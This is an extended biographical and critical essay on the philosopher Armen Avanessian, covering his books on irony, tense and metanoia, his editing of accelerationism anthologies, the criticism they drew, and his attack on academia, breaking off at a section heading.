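# Armen Avanessian: career, books and collaborations

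## From Vienna to Freie Universität Berlin, 1995–2014

Armen Avanessian, born in Vienna in 1973, is an Austrian philosopher and literary theorist who holds the chair of media theory at Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen. People outside literary studies know him mostly as an editor. He edited the first German collection on accelerationism and co-edited the English reader on it. Accelerationism is the view that the way to get beyond capitalism is to develop or redirect its technological and social forces instead of resisting them. Avanessian started out in literary studies. His first books are about irony and the grammar of tense, and his later claims about time and the future grew out of his work on tense.

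### Studies and first posts

Avanessian's *Curriculum Vitae* at Zeppelin Universität begins with his work as a tutor and assistant at the University of Vienna from 1995 to 1999. He received a Magister in philosophy there in 1999, roughly equal to a master's, and a doctorate in comparative literature at Bielefeld in 2004. According to *Armen Avanessian*, a biographical note from the Rotterdam art centre Kunstinstituut Melly, his supervisor at Bielefeld was Karl Heinz Bohrer, a critic best known for his writing on suddenness in modern literature.

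Avanessian studied philosophy and political science in Vienna and Paris, according to both the Melly note and the author note in *Operatoren der Spekulativen Poetik* (2021), an essay he wrote with the literary scholar Anke Hennig. His CV lists no Paris degree, so he most likely studied there for a while without graduating. Whose courses he took is unconfirmed. According to a story circulating online, he studied there under the philosopher Jacques Rancière, but neither note mentions Rancière.

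After his doctorate he left academia for a few years, working as a freelance journalist and as an editor at the philosophy journal *Le Philosophoire* in Paris, then in publishing in London. In 2007 he returned to academia at Freie Universität Berlin and stayed until 2014, with research posts at the Peter Szondi Institute of Comparative Literature and at Collaborative Research Centre 626, a large publicly funded group studying aesthetic experience and the blurring of boundaries between the arts. *Publikationen*, Zeppelin Universität's list of his works, shows a conventional and very busy start, with a conference on the aesthetics of liveliness in December 2007, another in London on contemporary art three months later, and a run of edited volumes on form, space and the Orpheus myth. He was a visiting fellow in the German departments of Columbia in 2011 and Yale in 2012.

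### The book on irony

Avanessian published his dissertation in 2010 as *Phänomenologie ironischen Geistes*, a play on Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. For the German Romantics around 1800, irony was a writer's habit of stepping back from what he had just asserted, as a reminder that somebody had taken up that position and could drop it again. This is broader than the everyday sense of saying the opposite of what one means. In the English edition, *Irony and the Logic of Modernity* (2015), Avanessian argues that modernity as a whole follows this logic.

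After an opening part on irony and rhetoric, Avanessian turns to ethics. It is unclear what could bind someone who can distance themselves from any commitment, and Hegel and Kierkegaard both treated the ironist as a moral problem for that reason. Stock examples of the ironist include the seducer and the dandy. Irony then takes its full form in the novel, where the narrator can understand more than the hero, and the reader more than both. Avanessian traces it through Proust, Musil and Joyce, including their use of quotation and parody.

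In the last part, on politics, Avanessian goes beyond the usual ground. In one tradition, which he traces through Nietzsche, Mikhail Bakhtin and Judith Butler, irony is subversive by its very structure. In another, running from the Romantic poet Eichendorff to Thomas Mann and Richard Rorty, it is the privilege of an elite. He sets these against each other as thesis and antithesis before turning to Kafka and Gilles Deleuze on the irony of the law. He also reads Carl Schmitt, Kafka and Rorty as three writers who saw the political paradoxes of the twentieth century as ironic. This claim covers both a jurist of dictatorship and a liberal pragmatist, and is so broad that it's hard to say what would count against it. An example of a modern conflict that isn't ironic would help.

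### Speculative realism and Spekulative Poetik

Around 2011 his interests shifted to speculative realism, a group of philosophies from the late 2000s whose proponents hold that thought can reach a reality independent of human minds. They all reject what the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux named correlationism, the view, dominant since Kant, that we only have access to the relation between thinking and being, never to either one alone. Beyond this, they agree on much less. According to Avanessian and Hennig, the American philosopher Graham Harman wants to drop the difference between subjects and objects, so that people can regard themselves as things among things, while Meillassoux's argument leads him to insist on how different objects are from us.

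Avanessian extended this quarrel to the study of literature through Spekulative Poetik (speculative poetics), the programme and bilingual platform he set up in Berlin. Poetics here means making, from the Greek *poiesis*. Aesthetics starts from what a reader or viewer perceives and experiences, so it treats the world only as somebody's perception, which looks a lot like correlationism. Dickmann (2021), in *Zu zweit schreiben ist ein Witz, ein gewolltes Missverständnis*, describes poetics in the pair's work as a polemical term against aesthetics. The pair call what they oppose the "aesthetic regime", which is Rancière's term, so he did influence Avanessian, whatever happened in Paris. A research centre for aesthetic experience funded part of this work.

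The programme differs from most speculative realism in its attachment to language. Many speculative realists thought twentieth-century philosophers had been too absorbed in language to notice the world. Avanessian and Hennig wanted to combine poststructuralist thought with the new ontology, and they treated literature and theory as ways of making things. In an interview with his friend Anja Aronowsky Cronberg, a writer on fashion, Avanessian said that a critic knows where he stands, whereas speculating means thinking without safe ground, and from the future back to the present.

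Sources differ on when the platform was founded and by whom. Avanessian and Hennig say they developed the project from 2011 on. Dickmann says the work began at Freie Universität in 2012, and Avanessian founded the platform that year according to the author note on the *Present Tense* page of Lehmanns, a German bookseller. The thinking probably came first, followed by the website with its events and translations. The Lehmanns note names only Avanessian as founder, while Hennig's own biography lists her as a co-founder. Dickmann credits them jointly with much of speculative realism's arrival in Germany.

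### *Present Tense*

Hennig studied Russian and German literature in Bochum, Moscow and Berlin and took her doctorate at the Szondi Institute. Her training shows in *Präsens* (2012), published in English as *Present Tense* (2015), the first book she and Avanessian wrote together. It starts from a puzzle about novels and relies on the Russian formalists, critics of the 1910s and 1920s who distinguished the *fabula* (the events in the order they happened) from the *sujet* (the order in which a text presents them).

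Theorists of fiction had long assumed that stories need the past tense. The German theorist Käte Hamburger gave the best account of why in 1957. Her stock example was the sentence "Tomorrow was Christmas", which is nonsense in conversation but reads naturally in a novel. "Tomorrow" belongs to the character's time and "was" to the narrator's, and a reader who goes along with both experiences Christmas Eve as happening now. The past tense in a novel therefore creates a fictional present rather than referring to the past. Avanessian and Hennig accept this and draw the awkward conclusion that a novel written this way can never show the past *as* past, because the telling always turns it into a present.

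Avanessian and Hennig open their introduction with their counterexample, a sentence from the German writer Kevin Vennemann's 2005 novel *Nahe Jedenew*: "It is barely three months ago that Mr Marian is not yet a doctor." Ordinary grammar would require "was not yet", which would have the reader look back on an earlier state from a single present. With "is", the reader has to keep two presents in mind without merging them, the one from which someone counts back three months and the earlier one in which Marian has no degree. Hamburger's sentence combines a past verb with a word for the future and yields a present, whereas Vennemann's combines a present verb with a phrase for the past, and the past stays past. Avanessian and Hennig call this effect asynchrony, defined as the insight that every present moment has an earlier one simultaneous with it.

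Avanessian and Hennig tell the history of the novel around this. In their account, classical novelists such as Thackeray and Zola assumed that the past could be told, and the avant-gardes denied it. Soviet writers of "factography", a documentary literature with the slogan "Down with the novel", used the present tense to record facts and get rid of fiction altogether. Édouard Dujardin and Arthur Schnitzler had already used it in interior monologues to record a character's thoughts. Going further met an old objection, that nobody can live through something and narrate it at the same time, so narration must come afterwards. But in fiction nothing happened beforehand. The reader constructs the story (fabula) from its telling (sujet) while reading, and both are equally present. Once novelists took that seriously, the present tense became a tense for fiction as well as for documents. By the end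 of the twentieth century, Claude Simon and Thomas Pynchon were writing historical novels in it. Avanessian and Hennig call such novels altermodern, a term they borrowed from art theory, according to a review extract on Schweitzer Online.

The history rests on a general theory of fiction, which they carried into all their later work. Linguists use the word *deixis* for the way "I", "here" and "now" get their meaning from whoever is speaking. They argue that fiction shifts all three at once, moving the point from which our words refer to this world rather than creating separate worlds. They also adopt the claim of the French linguist Gustave Guillaume, whom they edited in German, that tenses don't depict a time that already existed. On this view, children acquire their sense of before and after along with the tense system, and each use of a tense renews it. That would explain why people never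 tire of novels, since reading one lets them acquire their sense of time again.

Storytellers used the present tense long before 1900, as the "historical present" that livens up a scene. Avanessian and Hennig answer this obvious objection with different early cases, passages of madness, dream and hallucination in E. T. A. Hoffmann, Gogol and Strindberg. In these passages the present tense interrupts the story, and neither the character nor the narrator fully controls it. These are good examples, and they don't fit the idea that the present tense is a device for livening up a scene.

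The authors give more cause for doubt in a footnote, where they concede that even recent novels never seem to fit the concept of the asynchronous novel fully, and that its beginnings keep moving back to earlier texts. They present this as a peculiarity of the subject. A sceptic could say that something that never fully arrives and has no fixed beginning isn't much of a period, and that they have described a technique.

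Reviewers mostly praised the close readings. The bookseller WOB quotes J. J. Donahue in the library journal *CHOICE*, who liked the range of passages from novels in English, French, German and Russian and recommended the book to graduate students and researchers. Publishers choose such extracts, so we can learn little from them about specialists' objections. The library record's summary of *Present Tense: A Poetics* (2015) ranks the invention of the present-tense novel with the discovery of perspective in painting, but such claims are common in summaries of new books. The pair also edited a volume of essays on the present-tense novel (2013) and, with the poet Steffen Popp, *Poesie und Begriff* (2014), in which contemporary poets write about poetry.

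### *Metanoia*

Avanessian and Hennig recall scribbling the first sketches for their next book, a purely philosophical sequel, in Central Park during the fellowships. *Metanoia* (2014; English 2017) takes its title from the Greek for a change of mind, which is also the New Testament's word for repentance. Their model case is reading, as when someone reads Nietzsche or Adorno and becomes a Nietzschean or an Adornian. In the strong cases, the reader does more than add some opinions; the whole world shifts for him, and he grasps the change in himself and in his world together.

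Their explanation of why language has that power extends the theory of tense. They argue that language gives each of us the standpoint from which we know anything at all. We can locate ourselves in the present only because tense lets us lay out a stretch of time and connect it into a whole, and the same grammar lets us think beyond the here and now. A change in someone's language can therefore change their standpoint.

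Abduction drives such changes. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set this form of inference beside deduction and induction, and he illustrated the three with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans come from the bag, I can *deduce* that these are white. If these come from the bag and are white, I can *induce* that all the beans in it are white. If I find white beans on the table and know that the bag holds only white ones, I can guess, by abduction, that these came from the bag. *Metanoia* describes abduction as a move from a single case and a law to a connection. When the guess is made, nobody can settle whether anything corresponds to it. In Avanessian and Hennig's practice, unlike in Peirce's example, the theorist also invents the rule. The result then rests only on the theorist's own responsibility, which is where they think ethics enters.

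A correlationist could accept everything about the converted Nietzschean and conclude only that minds shape how people see the world, not that the world itself changes. Avanessian and Hennig give two replies. They distinguish a perspective, which a person can change alone, from a position, which changes only in an exchange with another person. They also hold that abductions create new facts, because people go on to act and build on them. The second reply works for institutions, markets and literary genres, which consist partly of what people believe. It is much weaker for fossils or stars, which Meillassoux had in mind when he attacked correlationism.

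They think universities stop the process halfway. Scholars write sentences like "Lacan would say about the algorithmic age that…", speculating in the conditional and in someone else's name so that no one has to answer for the thought. Avanessian took this complaint much further on his own in *Overwrite*, his attack on academia.

### The two books of 2019

The partnership continued after he left Freie Universität and ended with two books, *One + One* and *I – I*, both published by Merve Verlag in Berlin. The first moves from the novelists Kathy Acker and Chris Kraus to technology and economics. The second discusses science-fiction films, including *The Thing* and *Arrival*, drawing on theorists such as Donna Haraway. The *Operatoren* essay, a shortened and revised extract from *One + One*, explains the project's tools more plainly than anything else the two wrote.

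Avanessian and Hennig put several of those tools to new use, including hyperstition, a fiction or idea about the future that helps to make itself real. They compare it to a financial option, because once the contract exists, each party has a reason to bring about the price that pays. They object to the best-known definition, by the British philosopher Nick Land, that hyperstitions are fictions which make themselves real. Taken literally, it leaves nobody responsible and, they say, leads to a reactionary love of technology. For them, politics starts with asking who made each fiction.

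Avanessian and Hennig apply the same thought to artificial intelligence. They reject the idea, which they quote from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, that humans and animals are information-processing machines. They argue that a subject who only deduced and induced would be equivalent to a program, but that people also abduce and exist in relation to others. In their view, those who want people to be programmable have to make them so through discipline and control. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since they also take from the media theorist Luciana Parisi the point that data can alter the program that processes them. They are uneasy about their own idea as well. After discussing James Damore, the Google engineer who lost his job over a memo on women in technology, and the radicalisation of young men on YouTube, they ask whether anyone would really want a single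 book to overturn his view of the world and dictate his actions from then on.

The oddest feature of the two books is that "I", "you" and "we" alternate without labels to show who is speaking. Their motto is "You know it!", meaning that the truth lies with the other person and whoever is writing is always on the wrong track. It draws partly on psychoanalysis, where the patient credits the analyst with knowing what is wrong. Dickmann admired the approach, and although not knowing who was speaking frustrated him in places, he came to enjoy the challenge. His more serious criticism was that the analyses of the present, including those of Brexit and reproductive technology, were less impressive than the experiment in form and never fully integrated with it. He still recommended both books to literary theorists as a remarkable extension of what theory written as fiction can do.

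## Editing speculative realism and accelerationism at Merve Verlag, 2013–2018

Avanessian had been editing books for Merve Verlag for six years by the time it published *One + One* and *I – I*. Peter Gente founded the press as a collective in West Berlin in 1970, according to a Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung review of Philipp Felsch's history of Merve. It was named after Merve Lowien, Gente's partner at the time. Gente recalled in 032c's *We Salute PETER GENTE (1936–2014)* that everyone involved had to learn how to print. Merve began as a Marxist publisher, but in the late 1970s Gente and his later partner Heidi Paris turned to French theorists who were still unknown in Germany, including Foucault, Baudrillard, Deleuze and Guattari.

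Merve's books were small and squarish, with a rhomboid on the cover. Tom Lamberty, a later head of the press, says in Goethe-Institut's *Brilliant Dilletantes* that nobody in a West Berlin pub would have taken you seriously with 300 pages of Foucault, but a little Merve volume in your pocket made you extremely cool. Tribune (2022) mentions Deleuze and Jean-François Lyotard among the authors Merve published in this format. Both are very important to accelerationists, so Merve's regular readers already knew some of the background when Avanessian brought them the subject.

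At Merve Verlag, Avanessian edited a series called *Spekulationen* and became chief editor in 2014, according to Kunstinstituut Melly. He had probably given up the chief editorship by 2019, when a note from the Villa Aurora & Thomas Mann House described him as editor and publisher of a book series at Merve. *LB Dr. Armen Avanessian* (2021), a note from UdK Berlin, the art university where he was teaching, describes him as editor-at-large.

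### The first collections

Avanessian began in 2013 with *Realismus Jetzt* ("Realism Now"), a collection on speculative realism, which he was already promoting through his Berlin platform. That year he and Björn Quiring also edited *Abyssus Intellectualis*, on "speculative horror". Neither subject had much to do with politics. In *Irgendwas mit Beschleunigung* ("Something to Do with Acceleration"), a hostile article in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, Bach (2015) recalls that some readers had long wished for a political version of speculative realism. They got one in May 2013, when Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, two young theorists in London, posted a manifesto for an "accelerationist politics" online.

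Avanessian had published a German translation of the manifesto by December in *#Akzeleration*, a 96-page book that also included an essay by Nick Land and several by sceptics. One of the sceptics was Benjamin Noys, the British critic who had brought the word "accelerationism" into political theory to attack what it described.

The long text on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for *#Akzeleration* (2013) is almost certainly Avanessian's introduction, since it contains the phrase "Wille zur Zukunft" (will to the future), which Bach quotes from the introduction. Avanessian argues there that capitalism is extremely abstract, with forms of power and production that are everywhere and hard to picture, so its opponents need a mental map as sophisticated as the science and technology of the day. He calls this "epistemic acceleration", meaning that he primarily wants to speed up knowledge. He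 criticizes a left that fetishizes grassroots procedure and longs for authenticity, and he accuses the Occupy movement of a weak imagination.

He also warns against the cynical belief that things must get worse before they get better (*politique du pire*), and against the hope that capitalism's crises, if intense enough, will cancel out its contradictions and make it collapse by itself.

His other contribution to the book is an essay, "Krise – Kritik – Akzeleration", which has the same title, apart from the word order, as one he published in English that year. To judge from Bach's quotations, Avanessian thinks academic critique has become a soft skill that helps people's careers and keeps the system stable, and that critics judge society from an imagined ideal place outside it. He proposes giving up that place, accepting that people are alienated from the start, and using their entanglement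 in existing conditions to break through to different norms. Bach replies that if alienation is inescapable, rushing into a future built on it is a horrifying thought. That seems unfair, because Avanessian treats alienation as a starting point and says explicitly that norms can change from there. Bach's complaint that Avanessian lumps the Frankfurt School in with careerist critics is stronger.

On 14 December 2013 Avanessian and the Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, another contributor, held a symposium on accelerationism in Berlin.

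### The Accelerationist Reader

The English anthology, Robin Mackay and Avanessian's *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader*, is much larger, at 536 pages. Urbanomic, a press in Falmouth in south-west England, published it in May 2014 with Merve as co-publisher. Mackay, who now goes by Maya B. Kronic, runs Urbanomic. Mackay studied at Warwick in the 1990s, in the circle around Land, and published Land's collected writings in 2011. Avanessian came to the subject through the manifesto and speculative realism, so the older British material in the reader probably owes more to Mackay than to him.

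In 2014 Mackay told Roc Jiménez de Cisneros, in *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)*, that the book's editors wanted to trace where the various accelerationisms came from and ask whether the idea could now be a coherent position. They weren't trying to recruit anyone to a movement.

In their *Introduction*, Mackay and Avanessian call accelerationism "a political heresy". Accelerationists insist that the only radical response to capitalism is to accelerate the ways it already uproots people, dissolves old codes and turns particular things into abstractions. They reject the orthodox view that radicals should protest against capitalism, disrupt it, criticise it, or wait for its contradictions to destroy it.

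The reader has four parts, "Anticipations", "Ferment", "Cyberculture" and "Acceleration", and begins with Karl Marx's "Fragment on Machines", from his notebooks of 1857–58. Marx describes machinery taking over production until wealth depends more on society's general knowledge than on hours of labour. Capitalists use the machines they own to extract profit, but he suggests that the same machines could free people from work once they are no longer used for profit. Williams and Srnicek rely on this separation between a technology and the system that produced it. In *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, Cunningham (2015) objects that one would have to ignore a great many other passages in the notebooks to think Marx found this separation simple.

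The second part turns to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to do, or to go further into the movement of the market. They take the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche, and they call this movement *deterritorialisation*, the loosening of people, goods and desires from fixed places and rules. Lyotard wrote in the same year that capitalism would perish through excess, never from a bad conscience. In *Libidinal Economy* (1974) he claimed that nineteenth-century workers had enjoyed the exhaustion of factory labour as a release from village life and from their own bodies, but he later recanted.

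Land, Sadie Plant and the other members of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) took up these French texts in Britain in the 1990s and mixed them with cyberpunk fiction and jungle music. The French authors had written in the aftermath of May 1968, while Land was writing when capitalism seemed to have no rival. Noys calls the result "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

The last part collects recent work, with the manifesto at its centre. Srnicek says in Fillip's *Speed Trials* that the 2008 financial crisis was the decisive moment for him. He had trained on Deleuze, Alain Badiou and Slavoj Žižek, found that they offered little help in understanding the crisis, and turned to political economy. In *#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, Williams and Srnicek (2013) open with climate breakdown, which they rank as the gravest threat to humanity. They want to "repurpose" neoliberal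 infrastructure for common ends instead of smashing it. Their models include Soviet economists' experiments with cybernetic planning, and Cybersyn, the project that the British cybernetician Stafford Beer oversaw in Chile under Salvador Allende. They also want a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of economists and philosophers who prepared the ground for neoliberalism.

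### Land, the left version and Avanessian's choice

Land and the manifesto disagree about what drives technology forward. Land thinks that capitalism does and that nothing else could. In his view, investors help to produce a future by betting on it, and politics only slows the process down. He concludes that anyone who sides with the growth of intelligence must side with capital, whatever happens to human beings. In his later writings he no longer expects anything to follow capitalism.

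Williams and Srnicek think capitalism now holds technology back. Cunningham traces this view to the preface of 1859, where Marx argues that the existing relations of production eventually become fetters on the productive forces. The French authors preferred the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, in which "all that is solid melts into air". On Williams and Srnicek's view, socialists could remove capitalism and keep the machines, whereas Land thinks removing capitalism would stop the machines. Mackay, who takes both sides seriously, told Jiménez de Cisneros that the left had the "very, very difficult task" of proving that some motor other than consumer capitalism exists.

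Avanessian favoured left-wing accelerationism. His introduction to *#Akzeleration* praises Srnicek and Williams for bringing fresh air into a sterile left, and associates Land with apocalyptic fantasies. In February 2014 he co-wrote a newspaper article with them. *#Accelerationism* (2014), which the three wrote together, calls for the full automation of work, a shorter working week and a universal basic income. They want people to see losing a job to automation as a liberation, not a tragedy. They cite an Oxford estimate that automation could replace 47% of American jobs within about twenty years. The Oxford researchers had estimated how many jobs were technically at risk, and did not forecast how many would disappear.

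In late 2015 Avanessian told Timo Feldhaus of the art magazine *Spike* that politics today is roughly a matter of "understanding, reprogramming, and manipulating existing technological conditions". He credited accelerationists with viewing problems such as climate change and the situation of refugees on a global scale, because nobody can solve them locally.

The reader's two editors described accelerationism somewhat differently. In the German introduction, Avanessian writes that all accelerationists want to meet the contradictions of capitalism by sharpening them. A few months later, Mackay said it was wrong to think that accelerationism means accelerating contradictions, and that none of the reader's contributors advocate this. The corresponding sentence in the joint introduction is milder. It says accelerationists answer capitalism's contradictions with a "progressive attitude towards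 its constituent elements", as quoted in *#ACCELERATE and #AKZELERATION#2*, the launch announcement by the Berlin bookshop Pro qm. Avanessian may have changed his mind, or Mackay may have changed the sentence. The later wording suits the manifesto better, since reusing a logistics network doesn't sharpen any contradiction.

"Effective accelerationism" is a later Silicon Valley movement for the deregulated development of technology, especially AI. Noys (2025) points out in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that it borrows from Land. It is separate from the left-wing programme that Avanessian supported.

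### What Avanessian wrote and what he selected

Avanessian's name on the covers makes it easy to credit him with his contributors' ideas. ArtReview's *#Accelerate* (2014) makes the opposite mistake, naming Williams, who co-wrote the manifesto, as the reader's editor in place of Mackay. Avanessian jointly signed the reader's introduction and may have written half of it, but he wrote none of the other texts. Monoskop, an online archive for the arts and humanities, also lists no essay by him in *#Akzeleration#2* (2014), a German volume he edited with Mackay. It brought back Land, Williams and Srnicek and added newer authors such as Luciana Parisi and Tiziana Terranova. Moritz Gansen and Hannah Wallenfels translated it.

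In the later Merve collections, too, his own writing consists mainly of introductions written with his co-editors. He contributed by choosing the texts, bringing their authors to Berlin, and getting the texts into German quickly enough that German readers could follow the argument over the manifesto while it was still going on. He also helped carry the argument into Spanish with an anthology he and Mauro Reis edited for a Buenos Aires publisher in 2017.

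### Feminism, finance and ethnofuturisms

Critics noticed that most of the early accelerationists were men. On the day of the Berlin symposium, Avanessian also co-curated a one-day exhibition that included a video by the artist Hito Steyerl. According to *Touching on 14.12.13 at Kraupa-Tuskany Zeidler* (2013), a report on the show, the label beside her video described accelerationism in tiny type as "dead white Ferrari envy", an insult to anyone attracted to it. The reporter thought this the most apt comment of the weekend and found Avanessian's exhibition text hyper-masculine.

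The xenofeminists answered that charge without giving up the technology. They hold that nature is no reason to put up with an injustice, and that feminists should use science and reason to change what seems natural, including sex and reproduction. In an interview with Furtherfield, members of their collective, Laboria Cuboniks, explain that they met at a Berlin summer school in 2014, most likely the one Avanessian organised there that year. They thought it a serious mistake to dismiss reason, science and technology as permanently male.

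In 2015 he and Helen Hester, a British scholar of gender and technology and a member of the collective, edited *dea ex machina* for Merve. The title changes the god in "deus ex machina" to a goddess. They traced the ideas of Laboria Cuboniks back through Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti to Shulamith Firestone, who argued in 1970 that artificial reproduction could free women from childbearing. The English reader had already included Firestone as one precursor among many, but Hester and Avanessian gave accelerationism a feminist history of almost fifty years. Although Hester's part is easy to underrate, she belonged to the group whose ideas the book introduced to German readers.

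Also in 2015, Avanessian edited *The Making of Finance* with Gerald Nestler, an artist who works on financial markets. They wrote an eighteen-page introduction, according to Zeppelin University's list of publications. The subject follows from *#Akzeleration*, whose publisher begins its description of the book with the movements of the financial markets and asks who produces and controls them.

*Ethnofuturismen* (2018), which Avanessian edited with the writer and curator Mahan Moalemi, deals with futures imagined from the standpoint of a particular people or region, as in Afrofuturism, the best-known example. The subject addressed a weakness in early accelerationism, whose proponents mostly had the rich capitalist countries in mind. It is also hard to reconcile with Williams and Srnicek's manifesto. They wanted one universal modernity, more modern than capitalism, and had little sympathy for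 local attachments, whereas ethnofuturists assume that there are several futures.

### Criticism and his reply

Noys objected to accelerationism before most people had heard of it. His essay *Days of Phuture Past*, which Avanessian included in *#Akzeleration*, takes up Walter Benjamin's image of pulling the emergency brake on the train of progress. Noys argues that capitalism is fast but produces only repetitions and runs on rails towards disaster, so going faster won't lead anywhere new. Avanessian deserves credit for printing this essay alongside the manifesto. The English reader is five times as long but contains nothing by Noys.

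Cunningham makes the most damaging criticism of the left version of accelerationism. He argues that Williams and Srnicek confuse speeding up with changing direction. Their real proposal is to take over existing technology and use it for something else, which socialists from Marx to Brecht had wanted without calling it acceleration. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is their obvious example of capitalist speed, yet they can't endorse it and only hint at other uses for its mathematics. Cunningham also quotes the artist Patricia Reed, who jokingly suggests in the reader that the hashtag would have been less popular if it had accurately described a plan to redesign infrastructure and institutions.

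Cunningham also argues that engineers and investors developed finance and logistics for profit, so nobody can assume that these systems will work for another purpose once the owners have gone. Mackay concedes part of this, telling Jiménez de Cisneros that each technology needs much analysis before anyone can say how deeply it is tied to capitalism. Cunningham can't find anyone in the manifesto who would carry out its programme. Williams and Srnicek mention rebuilding class power in passing, but their left-wing Mont Pelerin Society looks more like rule by experts.

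Nina Power, who contributed to *dea ex machina*, makes some of the same points in *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* (2015). She lists four weak spots: labour, the order in which technology and revolution are supposed to come, scale in time and space, and the repressive side of the state. Bach asks more bluntly who is accelerating what, how and to what end. He finds the concrete proposals, such as apps and new virtual currencies, oddly reformist, and warns that earlier avant-gardes who worshipped technology, above all the Italian Futurists, ended up close to fascism. The comparison fits Land better than people who were asking for a basic income, but Noys has since given it some support. He observes that the word "accelerationism" now turns up mostly in the corporate world and among violent far-right groups who want to accelerate racial conflict, and he takes both as signs that the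 right-wing version has lasted.

A simpler, popular objection is that accelerationists want to speed up the destruction. Avanessian answered it in *Hyperanticipation in Planetary Times*, an interview with Andreu Belsunces for the website Weird Economies. He says it is a misunderstanding that accelerationists want "to blindly speed everything up and destroy everything first", and partly blames the word itself, which was catchy but misleading. He rejects equating technological progress with capitalism and growth, and thinks markets keep people from using technology in progressive ways. A writer in the magazine Electra defends the manifesto similarly, arguing that Williams and Srnicek wanted to use the tools that dug the hole to undo it.

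This account is right about the manifesto and Avanessian's own texts. He had rejected *politique du pire* in print in 2013, long before the interview. It is less convincing about the reader as a whole. Land wanted to abandon caution, Lyotard wrote that destruction could only come from a more thorough liquidation, and Mackay admits that the writing of the 1990s was reckless, so readers who took the book's definition of accelerationism literally weren't being careless.

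The reply also makes Cunningham's objection harder to answer. The more firmly Avanessian separates his position from blind speed, the closer it comes to a familiar socialist demand for control over technology, and the less informative the name "accelerationism" becomes. He told Belsunces that the democratic institutions to exercise that control on a planetary scale still have to be found.

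## Art schools, exhibitions, film and theatre, 2013–2021

After leaving Freie Universität in 2014, Avanessian held only visiting posts and residencies for seven years, most of them in the art world. He criticized universities in *Überschrift* (2015), which came out in English as *Overwrite* in 2017. The German title means "heading", but literally it suggests writing over something.

### The attack on the university

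Avanessian thinks the university's ideals of free and critical thought do much of the damage that people usually blame on the market. In his view, these ideals cause academics' depression and the constant pressure on them to innovate, and also helped shape modern capitalism. In *Overwrite* (2017), the publisher, Sternberg Press, says only that this view "might be true".

Students and staff at LMU München chose excerpts from Avanessian's writing for *Grenzbesprechungen in R U104B* (2017), a reader for a seminar on the state of their own institute. In these excerpts, he takes his history largely from William Clark, a historian of the research university. Before 1800, degree candidates mostly had to defend accepted doctrine in a debate, and a dissertation was little more than a list of theses for that debate. In Berlin, the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte and his allies demanded a written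 work that contributed something original. Fichte wanted the university to train "artists in learning". The Prussian police ministry helped found the university, and Avanessian enjoys the irony of a minister ordering scholars to think for themselves.

Scholars have had to be small-scale artists ever since. Avanessian says they get depressed partly because they still believe in freely developing their creativity while secure jobs disappear. Universities have made this worse since 1968 by hiding their hierarchies behind egalitarian manners.

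The best passages draw on Avanessian's own years at a Collaborative Research Centre. Reading groups at such centres keep their texts to about twenty pages, which he compares to the three-minute limit for songs on commercial radio. The organisers do this because the guests are busy and everyone should be able to take part. As a result, people who revere great books read only excerpts of them together, and they search those excerpts for something to quote in the next funding application.

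His most ingenious example is the self-written reference, where a former student asks a professor for a reference and the professor offers to sign one the student writes. Avanessian admits that he has no study to show how common this is, but he argues that it's too widespread to be a quirk of overworked professors and that it follows from the ideal of 1800. In his view, nobody can measure originality from outside, so only the candidate can vouch for it. But overwork is widespread too, and it gives professors an obvious reason to let somebody else do the writing.

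Avanessian's remedy depends on a distinction he takes from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Universities treat knowledge as something hidden in an object, which a clever person can find without being changed, whereas truth is something a person makes and is changed by making. Avanessian turns this into a rule, modelled on Kant's categorical imperative, that scholars should try to write the kind of text they themselves read as primary literature instead of adding to the secondary literature. He also thinks they should examine the politics of their own workplace, which he says radical theorists hardly ever do. Hito Steyerl had made the same complaint about political artists. The remedy also includes writing with someone else. Dickmann sees the later books with Hennig as a cooperative answer to the solitary writing that universities encourage.

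Avanessian identifies the problem better than he solves it. Requiring everyone to write primary texts would demand even more originality than Fichte did. Avanessian could answer that he wants writers to change and doesn't care about novelty, but a hiring committee can't assess such a change either, and two people who write together still need someone to employ them.

A reviewer in *Texte zur Kunst* called the book a "dramatic, rousing critique" of the university, a line Sternberg Press uses as a blurb. Avanessian regularly worked with the magazine, according to the introduction to A*Desk's *An interview with Armen Avanessian. Power and sabotage in contemporary art* (2017), so the praise isn't fully independent. The Munich seminar is better evidence, because its organisers paired him with Jacques Derrida in a session on how much political force their discipline has. At least some people in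 the kind of institute he was attacking thought he was worth arguing with.

### Into the art schools

His CV at Zeppelin Universität lists visiting posts at art schools in Nuremberg, Vienna, Copenhagen, Basel and Hamburg, another at CalArts near Los Angeles, and a guest professorship in comparative literature at Paris 8. He was also philosopher-in-residence at V-A-C, an art foundation in Moscow, from 2018 to 2021, and a fellow at the Thomas Mann House in Los Angeles from September to December 2019.

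CalArts' *Aesthetics & Politics Program Welcomes Armen Avanessian* (2015) also says he studied in Paris with Jacques Rancière. This makes the account somewhat more credible, since colleges usually get such biographies from the people they hire.

Avanessian told the French art magazine *Zérodeux* that philosophers were turning to the art world because universities hadn't made room for new theory, and because art schools and galleries picked up ideas faster. He thought this was useful but also "deeply problematic", because artists have less training in reading philosophy and want to use it at once. When speculative realism became fashionable at Goldsmiths, the London college where the movement held its founding conference in 2007, students began making "object-oriented" sculptures, which he didn't think worked. He said that art that really broke with correlationism would have to give up the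 relation between an object and its beholder, and that nobody could yet describe such art.

Avanessian also said that philosophers should work with artists rather than write about them. He told Timo Feldhaus of *Spike* that the art world was just as corrupt as academia but more fun. His longest partnership with an artist was with the illustrator Andreas Töpfer. Their book *Speculative Drawing* (2014) presents fifteen books from the Spekulative Poetik platform, and Töpfer also drew for Avanessian's later projects.

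### The time complex

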